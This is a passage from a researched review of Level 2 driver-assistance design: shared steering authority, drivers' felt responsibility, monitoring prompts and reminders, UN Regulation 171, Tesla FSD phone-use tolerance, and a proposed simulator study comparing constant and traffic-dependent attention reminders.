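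Drivers were poor judges of how much control they had. They rated their steering authority at 5.1 out of 7 on average, with no significant difference between the kinds of handover, even though the car's share of the steering varied considerably. Their steering changed with the guidance, so they were apparently responding to something the ratings didn't capture. Ratings of felt responsibility may have the same weakness.

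### Help that does what the driver intends

A driver has to push against the automation only when its steering differs from what the driver intends. Designers can therefore reduce the driver's effort without reducing the automation's authority by matching its actions more closely to the driver's intentions.

*Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (2021) tested this idea with braking. Nineteen young men drove a simulated car at about 60 km/h. Another car cut in 30 metres ahead and suddenly slowed to 47 or 29 km/h. In half of the 40 trials, the driver's car began braking automatically after 0.1 seconds. In pilot tests, drivers had needed about 0.7 seconds to reach the pedal.

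The participants didn't know they were being assisted. After each trial, they rated how much control they had felt over the car's speed, and the average was above 5.1 out of 7 in every condition. Neither the assistance (p = 0.888) nor the level of danger (p = 0.897) significantly affected these ratings. Participants also thought they had driven better when they were assisted, and they did keep a steadier speed afterwards.

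This is encouraging for designers who want to help drivers without making them feel less in control, although the experiment had too few participants to rule out a small drop in that feeling. The car had begun braking before the participants could, yet they felt just as much in control as when they braked alone. If felt responsibility works in the same way, hidden help could leave drivers feeling responsible for rescues that were largely the car's doing. However, the experiment measured only agency, and Level 2 drivers know that their car can brake for them.

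Such help also depends on the car detecting the danger. If it misses a motorcyclist, it can't share the driver's intention to avoid one.

### Cooperative steering in cars on sale

Some Level 2 cars let drivers steer within the lane without switching off the lane centring, and researchers call this cooperative steering. For *Design intent gets lost in translation*, an IIHS survey, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) asked 1,260 owners of Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan cars about cooperative steering. At the time, the Ford and Nissan systems allowed it, while the Tesla and GM systems did not.

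Most owners of all four makes thought their system was cooperative. A Tesla or GM owner who believes this might steer around a pothole and then expect the car to keep centring itself, although their correction has switched that off. This mistake would leave nobody steering the car. The survey didn't include observations of driving, so it can't show how often this happens.

The researchers also showed owners videos of more and less hazardous situations. In all of them, owners of cooperative systems were more likely to want to steer towards one side of the lane. They were also more likely to want their hands on the wheel when a large vehicle was in the next lane.

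Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues conclude that cooperative steering may help keep drivers engaged. This is plausible, because these drivers can make a small correction without restarting the system. But people who like to steer may also be more likely to choose cars with cooperative steering. And wanting to hold the wheel beside a truck doesn't show that these owners do so, or that they felt more responsible than the other owners.

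### Authority that changes with the situation

If a fixed α is too strong in one situation and too weak in another, designers can let it vary. *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority* proposes basing α on how soon the car will cross the edge of its lane. The guidance can then be light when the car has plenty of room and stronger when it's about to leave the lane.

Suppose α, which sets how strongly the automation steers, is 0.2 when the car is at least 4 seconds from the lane marking and rises steadily to 1 when it's 1 second away. On a quiet road, the driver would do most of the steering, which might help them feel responsible. If they drifted towards the edge of the lane, the automation would push back up to five times as hard as it does when α is 0.2.

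But this rule would work against a driver who had to leave the lane to avoid a motorcyclist the automation hadn't detected. If the car were 0.85 metres from the lane marking and moving sideways at 1 metre per second, it would cross the marking in 0.85 seconds, so α would rise to 1. Holding the wheel 10 degrees from the automation's angle would then take 1 N m of torque instead of 0.2 N m. The automation would resist the swerve as if it were the danger, and the sudden change in the wheel's feel could startle the driver halfway through.

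Steering authority can also depend on the driver's state. *Evaluating Shared Control in Real-World Conditions* (2026) describes a real-car test of a steering system that switches between ordinary power steering, shared control and full automation. Driver monitoring triggers the switches, and forces on the wheel signal each switch to the driver. The paper reports a lower risk of leaving the lane and more attentive drivers. However, the steering system steps in to protect a driver who is steering by hand, whereas a Level 2 driver supervises automation that is already steering.

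If the car takes more authority when the driver looks away, it protects the driver in that moment, but over time drivers may learn that they can look away safely. The car may also reach its limits while the driver is still distracted, and then return control when they are least ready. The Leeds experiment gives some idea of the consequences, because when the car asked drivers to take over, guided them strongly and then left them to steer alone, half of them became less steady in their lane.

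Grip is another possible signal. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* describes a simulator experiment in which the automation's authority depended on muscle activity in the driver's forearm, which increases with a tighter grip. Eighteen attentive or distracted participants made double lane changes. A driver may grip the wheel tightly out of confidence about where to go or out of fear, so a system that always gives way to a tight grip would sometimes give way to a panicking driver.

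Adaptive steering systems can reduce conflict with the driver. *MPC-based Haptic Shared Steering System* (2021) tested a controller with changing authority on 19 people in a Toyota simulator and found fewer conflicts than with a commercial lane-keeping system. Gómez Mena (2024), in *Adaptive Haptic Shared Control for Vehicle Steering*, had less success with a system that adjusted its guidance to each driver's steering as visibility changed. In a simulator test with 16 drivers, it ranked above a fixed setting designed for poor visibility but below one designed for good visibility. When visibility fell during the drive, half the drivers went along with the guidance, so the system kept its good-visibility settings instead of adapting to the drivers as intended.

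Work on adaptive steering has continued with *Human-oriented adaptive shared steering control for intelligent vehicles* (2025), which aims to suit drivers' abilities and reduce conflict, and *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control methodology of intelligent vehicle* (2026), which aims to reduce the risk of leaving the lane. Neither is mainly about felt responsibility, and it's unclear whether either of them, or the real-car test, also asked drivers how responsible they felt. The closest recent work may be *Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles*, which also asked whether drivers agreed with the car's decisions to hand over control. That question would be useful in tests of adaptive authority too, because a driver who disagrees with the car's decision may not feel responsible for what happens next.

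## Displays, prompts and driver monitoring that respond to the situation

George and colleagues leave designers with the problem of how to keep drivers feeling appropriately responsible even when the driving demands little of them. They also report that drivers in Delft linked responsibility to having to supervise or correct the car. Designers could therefore make drivers feel responsible by giving them more to correct, but a car that needs more correcting is less safe.

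Designers therefore have to give drivers something to notice or do without making the automation worse. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, mostly with Level 3 automation. They recorded drivers' glances, braking and opinions, but hardly ever how responsible drivers felt.

### Asking drivers to watch before a likely hazard

A monitoring request is a prompt for the driver to watch the road because they may soon have to take over. The automation stays on, and often the driver doesn't have to take over. The car can issue the request based on its map position, for instance when it approaches roadworks or a pedestrian crossing, without having detected anything.

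Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested spoken monitoring prompts in a Level 3 simulator in Munich. They recruited 41 people and analysed the driving of 38, who played games on a tablet while the car drove through a city at 50 km/h. In one session, a voice said "Please monitor" 12 seconds before every zebra crossing. If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request followed 7 seconds later, leaving drivers 5 seconds to avoid hitting them. In another session, drivers got only the takeover request.

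| | Monitoring request, then takeover request | Takeover request only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eyes on the road when the takeover request came | 61 of 68 | 15 of 67 |
| Time until the driver started braking | 1.86 s | 2.30 s |
| Smallest time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |

Braking 0.44 seconds earlier, at a deceleration of 8 m/s², takes another 13 km/h off the car's speed. Drivers braked needlessly at only one of 114 crossings without pedestrians, and 31 of the 38 drivers preferred the system with monitoring requests.

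The monitoring requests drew attention to the crossings, but between crossings drivers looked at the road only about 18% of the time, not significantly more than the 16% without requests. This is acceptable at Level 3, where drivers may look away. A Level 2 driver should already be watching, and might take "Please monitor" to mean that they can stop after the crossing.

In a final session, the pedestrians stepped out after a monitoring request, but no takeover request followed. Three of the 38 drivers hit them even though they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and all three said afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request. The others started braking after 2.37 seconds on average, compared with 1.82 seconds at their second takeover request, and their smallest time to collision fell from 2.91 to 1.98 seconds. Part of that fall may be because a takeover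 request also switched off the automation, which slowed the car slightly. But the Volvo drivers whom Pipkorn and colleagues analysed in 2021 also watched and waited. A monitoring request gets drivers to look up, but they may still wait for a takeover request before they act.

Drivers may also stop responding to requests that usually turn out to need no action. Pedestrians appeared at two in five crossings in the main sessions, surely far more often than a real car would need its driver's help. Lu and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which frequent notices that required no response produced this "cry wolf" effect.

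They also describe a 2013 simulator experiment without takeover requests. A symbol showed drivers when the automation was uncertain, for example because the vehicle ahead was driving between two lanes. When the automation then failed, drivers who had seen the symbol intervened with more time to spare. Perhaps it helped that they had no further warning to wait for. However, the symbol would not appear if the car completely failed to detect a motorcyclist, because the automation would not register any uncertainty.

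### Leaving lane changes to the driver

Another approach is to give the driver a real task from time to time. Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping the driver in the loop through semi-automated or manual lane changes*, had 85 people each take three rides of about 12.5 minutes in a BMW simulator with Level 3 automation. Each ride included four lane changes:

- In one ride, the car changed lanes by itself.
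- In another, drivers put their hands on the wheel and pressed the indicator, and the car then changed lanes at Level 2 under their supervision.
- In a third, drivers switched the automation off and changed lanes by hand.

Between lane changes, drivers could answer trivia questions on a screen. Near the end of every ride, the vehicle ahead braked hard, and drivers had 4.7 seconds after a takeover request to brake or swerve.

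| | Car changed lanes | Driver started the change, car assisted | Driver changed lanes by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time looking at the road or mirrors between lane changes | 10.5% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Time looking at the quiz between lane changes | 61.9% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| Time until drivers started braking | 1.81 s | 1.94 s | 1.66 s |
| Time until they braked hardest | 2.96 s | 2.64 s | 2.49 s |
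| Satisfaction, from −2 to 2 | 1.26 | 0.82 | 0.48 |

Both kinds of driver involvement slightly changed where drivers looked minutes later, when the car required nothing of them, but people still spent about four times as long looking at the quiz as at the road. Drivers who had been involved in the lane changes liked the system less, but they reached full braking sooner, and those who swerved steered more smoothly.

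The assisted lane changes are closest to Level 2, and drivers were slowest to start braking after that ride. They started 0.28 seconds later than after the ride with manual lane changes, and the car travels about 7.6 metres in that time at its speed of 27 m/s. Dillmann and colleagues suggest that these drivers were unsure how the system would react. The researchers had explained beforehand how to use each system but not how responsibility shifted, though a voice told drivers to supervise when the assisted lane change began.

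Every emergency in this experiment came with a warning, so the results can't show what happens when the automation fails without one. Nkusi and colleagues found that Level 2 drivers who were used to announced limits reacted faster, which is more relevant here, though their study didn't assign drivers to groups at random.

A driver who looks up from a quiz to change lanes by hand might also pull out in front of another vehicle. Dillmann and colleagues didn't test this risk, because they suggested overtaking only when the neighbouring lane was free. On an empty road there is nobody to overtake, so manual lane changes would give drivers the least to do on the roads where some of them report feeling least responsible.

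### Symbols that show who is in charge

A dashboard symbol can stay lit throughout a quiet stretch without requiring the driver to do anything. For their 2020 thesis, Erhardsson and Lidander designed two sets of symbols for a car with manual, Level 2 and Level 4 modes. One set showed who was responsible, so it looked the same in manual driving and at Level 2. The other used circles around a person and a car to show how control was divided between the two.

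Erhardsson and Lidander included both sets of symbols in an online survey, which 101 people answered. Respondents matched the symbols to statements such as "I am currently in charge of the driving" and "I can lay back and relax".

People recognised the symbols for manual driving but had trouble with the others. In the first set, the word "driver" appeared under the Level 4 symbol too, and many respondents thought it meant a human. In the second, only 9% of respondents thought the Level 4 symbol meant they could relax. Respondents mostly matched the Level 2 symbol both to being in charge and to only having to monitor the car. One respondent wanted to know which parts of the driving the car was handling. Another assumed from the circles that "my brain is needed at least a little."

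Erhardsson and Lidander concluded that a symbol alone was not enough to communicate responsibility. Even if their circles were drawn better, an accurate picture of who controls the car could suggest that a Level 2 driver hardly matters, because the driver has all of the assigned responsibility but does little of the steering. Naming the responsible person avoids this, but the symbol would then stay the same in manual driving and Level 2, which makes it easy to stop noticing.

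The survey tested whether people at a screen understood the symbols, not whether they felt responsible. In the later hands-free Level 2 test by Witt and colleagues, the instrument cluster showed drivers which functions were available and active. Afterwards, four of 18 drivers still thought they didn't have to watch the road all the time, and four thought the car would always warn them early if they had to intervene. The display showed the system's status rather than the driver's role, so this is only indirect evidence about responsibility symbols.

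### Reminders whose timing depends on traffic

Camera-based reminders respond to what the driver is doing. In Witt and colleagues' test car, a chime and a message came after the driver had looked away for 3 to 5 seconds. An urgent takeover request followed four seconds later. After another four seconds, the car began to brake in jerks and would stop unless the driver pressed a pedal.

At 70 mph, the car travels 94 to 156 metres before the first reminder and at least 344 metres before it starts to stop. Witt and colleagues made the car drift only when drivers were attentive, so their results don't show whether these reminders regain a distracted driver's attention in time.

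The timings were the same on an empty highway as behind a truck. A designer could instead let drivers look away for longer when there is little traffic. Suppose the reminder comes after 2 seconds if the car has detected another vehicle nearby and after 5 seconds if it hasn't. The car is doing 50 km/h, and the driver looks down when it is 20 metres behind a motorcycle travelling at 40 km/h. The collision is then

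20 m ÷ 2.8 m/s ≈ 7.2 seconds away.

If the car has detected the rider, the reminder leaves the driver 5.2 seconds, and the car would probably have slowed down anyway. If the car has failed to detect the rider, it doesn't brake and the reminder comes later, leaving 2.2 seconds in which only the driver can prevent the crash.

Varying the timing is more useful when the car detects something it can't handle, such as confusing roadworks. It can then get the driver's attention before reaching its limits.

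A designer could also set a strict limit everywhere on how long drivers can disengage before a reminder, and only shorten it near hazards that the car has detected or that appear on its map. If the car failed to detect a motorcyclist, the limit would not shorten, but the basic one would still apply. Drivers would get more reminders on empty roads, however, and the Tesla drivers whom Mueller and colleagues filmed for a month learned to time their disengagement around the reminders.

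### What the UN rules require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect on 22 September 2024, sets the conditions for approving advanced Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it. According to CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, the regulation keeps the driver fully responsible for monitoring the surroundings and the system.

UNECE, the United Nations commission that hosts the negotiations, reports in *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* that the latest series of amendments has been adopted. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) explains in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the amendments allow a car to overtake or make other manoeuvres without asking the driver to confirm. During these manoeuvres, drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere. The system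 must also check that the driver is looking ahead.

The type of road therefore determines what drivers must do with their hands, but they must keep looking ahead on every road. The amendments also move away from the approach that Dillmann and colleagues tested, because drivers no longer have to confirm an overtaking manoeuvre and so have one less decision to make.

ETSC objects that a camera can't tell whether someone looking at the road is thinking about something else. The Volvo track test supports this objection, since nearly all the drivers who crashed were looking ahead.

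Some governments had doubts too. UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that Norway welcomed the improved driver monitoring but thought hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China asked for evidence that the earlier rules were safe enough. The head of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and weren't meant to fix safety deficiencies.

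A UNECE proposal to supplement the previous series of *UN R171* (2026) would let cars drive at up to 130 km/h on highway-like roads without asking the driver to hold the wheel. Another proposal for *UN R171* (2026) would clarify how cars assess whether the driver is visually engaged. UNECE's working party amended both proposals and sent them to a vote in November 2026.

### Tesla and phone use

Tesla is a real example of supervision demands that vary with traffic. On December 4, 2025, Elon Musk was asked whether the latest version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) allowed texting while driving. "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," he replied, a month after promising the feature, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk claims Tesla FSD drivers can now text and drive*. Safety experts told Fortune (2025) that this was illegal.

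In an informal road test, reposted by Longport as *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving's ability to let you text and drive*, the car sometimes allowed phone use without a reminder but told the driver to pay attention in heavy congestion. The result fits Musk's description, but one such test can't establish what triggers the software's reminders.

Tesla's manual still requires drivers to supervise the car constantly, even though the monitoring system apparently allowed phone use. A driver who reads messages for a minute without a reminder may reasonably conclude that the road doesn't need watching. Nobody seems to have measured whether that driver also feels less responsible.

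No regulator appears to have acted on the tolerance of phone use itself. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, was already investigating 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations with FSD on, and had received 62 complaints by December 2025. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that many drivers in accidents said the car gave no warning before behaving erratically.

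In March 2026, NHTSA escalated a separate investigation of 3.2 million Teslas, over evidence that FSD can fail to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* adds that the agency knows of incidents in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Such failures would affect any reminder that depends on traffic, because a car that misses the vehicle ahead will register less traffic than there is.

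*Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes owners posting videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and watching television. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a September letter in which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US transportation secretary for action, citing 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how well Tesla's safeguards work when drivers wear hats or sunglasses to interfere with detection. The videos don't show how common such behaviour is or whether tolerating phone use encouraged it.

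It's unclear whether the current version of FSD still tolerates phones.

### Constant or varying demands

Requiring the same attention at all times matches the law, is easy to explain and doesn't depend on the car detecting danger. But most reminders will come when nothing is wrong, and drivers may learn to do just enough to pass the camera's checks. Varying the requirement with the situation would produce fewer pointless reminders and fit the behaviour of many drivers, who say they already relax in light traffic.

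Varying how much attention the car demands is hardest to justify when the automation fails without warning, because the car then gives the driver the most freedom just when the driver needs to be watching. Demanding less on quiet roads could plausibly also reinforce drivers' impression that watching the road isn't their job there, and so make them feel even less responsible, though this hasn't been tested.

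For Level 2, requiring a strict minimum of driver attention everywhere, with extra prompts at known hazards, seems better than allowing drivers more freedom on quiet roads, though it would annoy some drivers when the road is empty. A carmaker could defend the extra freedom more easily if it could show that its cars miss almost nothing on quiet roads, but a carmaker that confident could offer Level 3 there and accept the liability.

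### A test that a design team could run

A simulator study could compare constant reminders, which appear after 3 seconds everywhere, with the varying ones described above. Drivers would be randomly assigned to one design or the other, with the same route and Level 2 automation for both. Everyone would drive a quiet segment of at least ten minutes, then a critical one in which the car fails to detect a motorcyclist and gives no warning. Each driver should experience only one such failure, because people who have experienced one may watch for the next.

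At the end of each segment, a voice would ask drivers to rate, from 1 to 10, how responsible they had felt during the last minute. George and colleagues recommend tracking drivers' perceptions within trials in this way. After a near miss, though, the rating may reflect the rescue more than the danger. For an additional group, the simulator could freeze as the motorcyclist comes into view, so that drivers give their rating before anyone has reacted. A busy but harmless segment would help separate the effect of danger from the effect of having more to do.

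The team would also record where drivers looked, how long their longest glance away lasted, every intervention (including needless ones) and the smallest time to collision. Counting crashes wouldn't be enough. If 8% of drivers crashed with one design and 4% with the other, the team would need about 550 drivers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Smallest time to collision requires fewer. In Lu and colleagues' session without a takeover request, it varied between drivers with a standard deviation of about 0.8 seconds. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 0.3 seconds takes

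2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 112 drivers per group.

Before starting, the team should write down which results would count against the varying design. The most serious would be a minimum time to collision at least 0.3 seconds shorter than with constant reminders. This should rule the design out even if its drivers felt more responsible on the quiet road, because they would have come closer to hitting the motorcyclist. If the times were similar but drivers felt less responsible in the quiet segment, the design would have failed to solve the problem that George and colleagues posed. If drivers felt more responsible there but looked away just as much and reacted no sooner, the design would have improved little besides their responsibility ratings.
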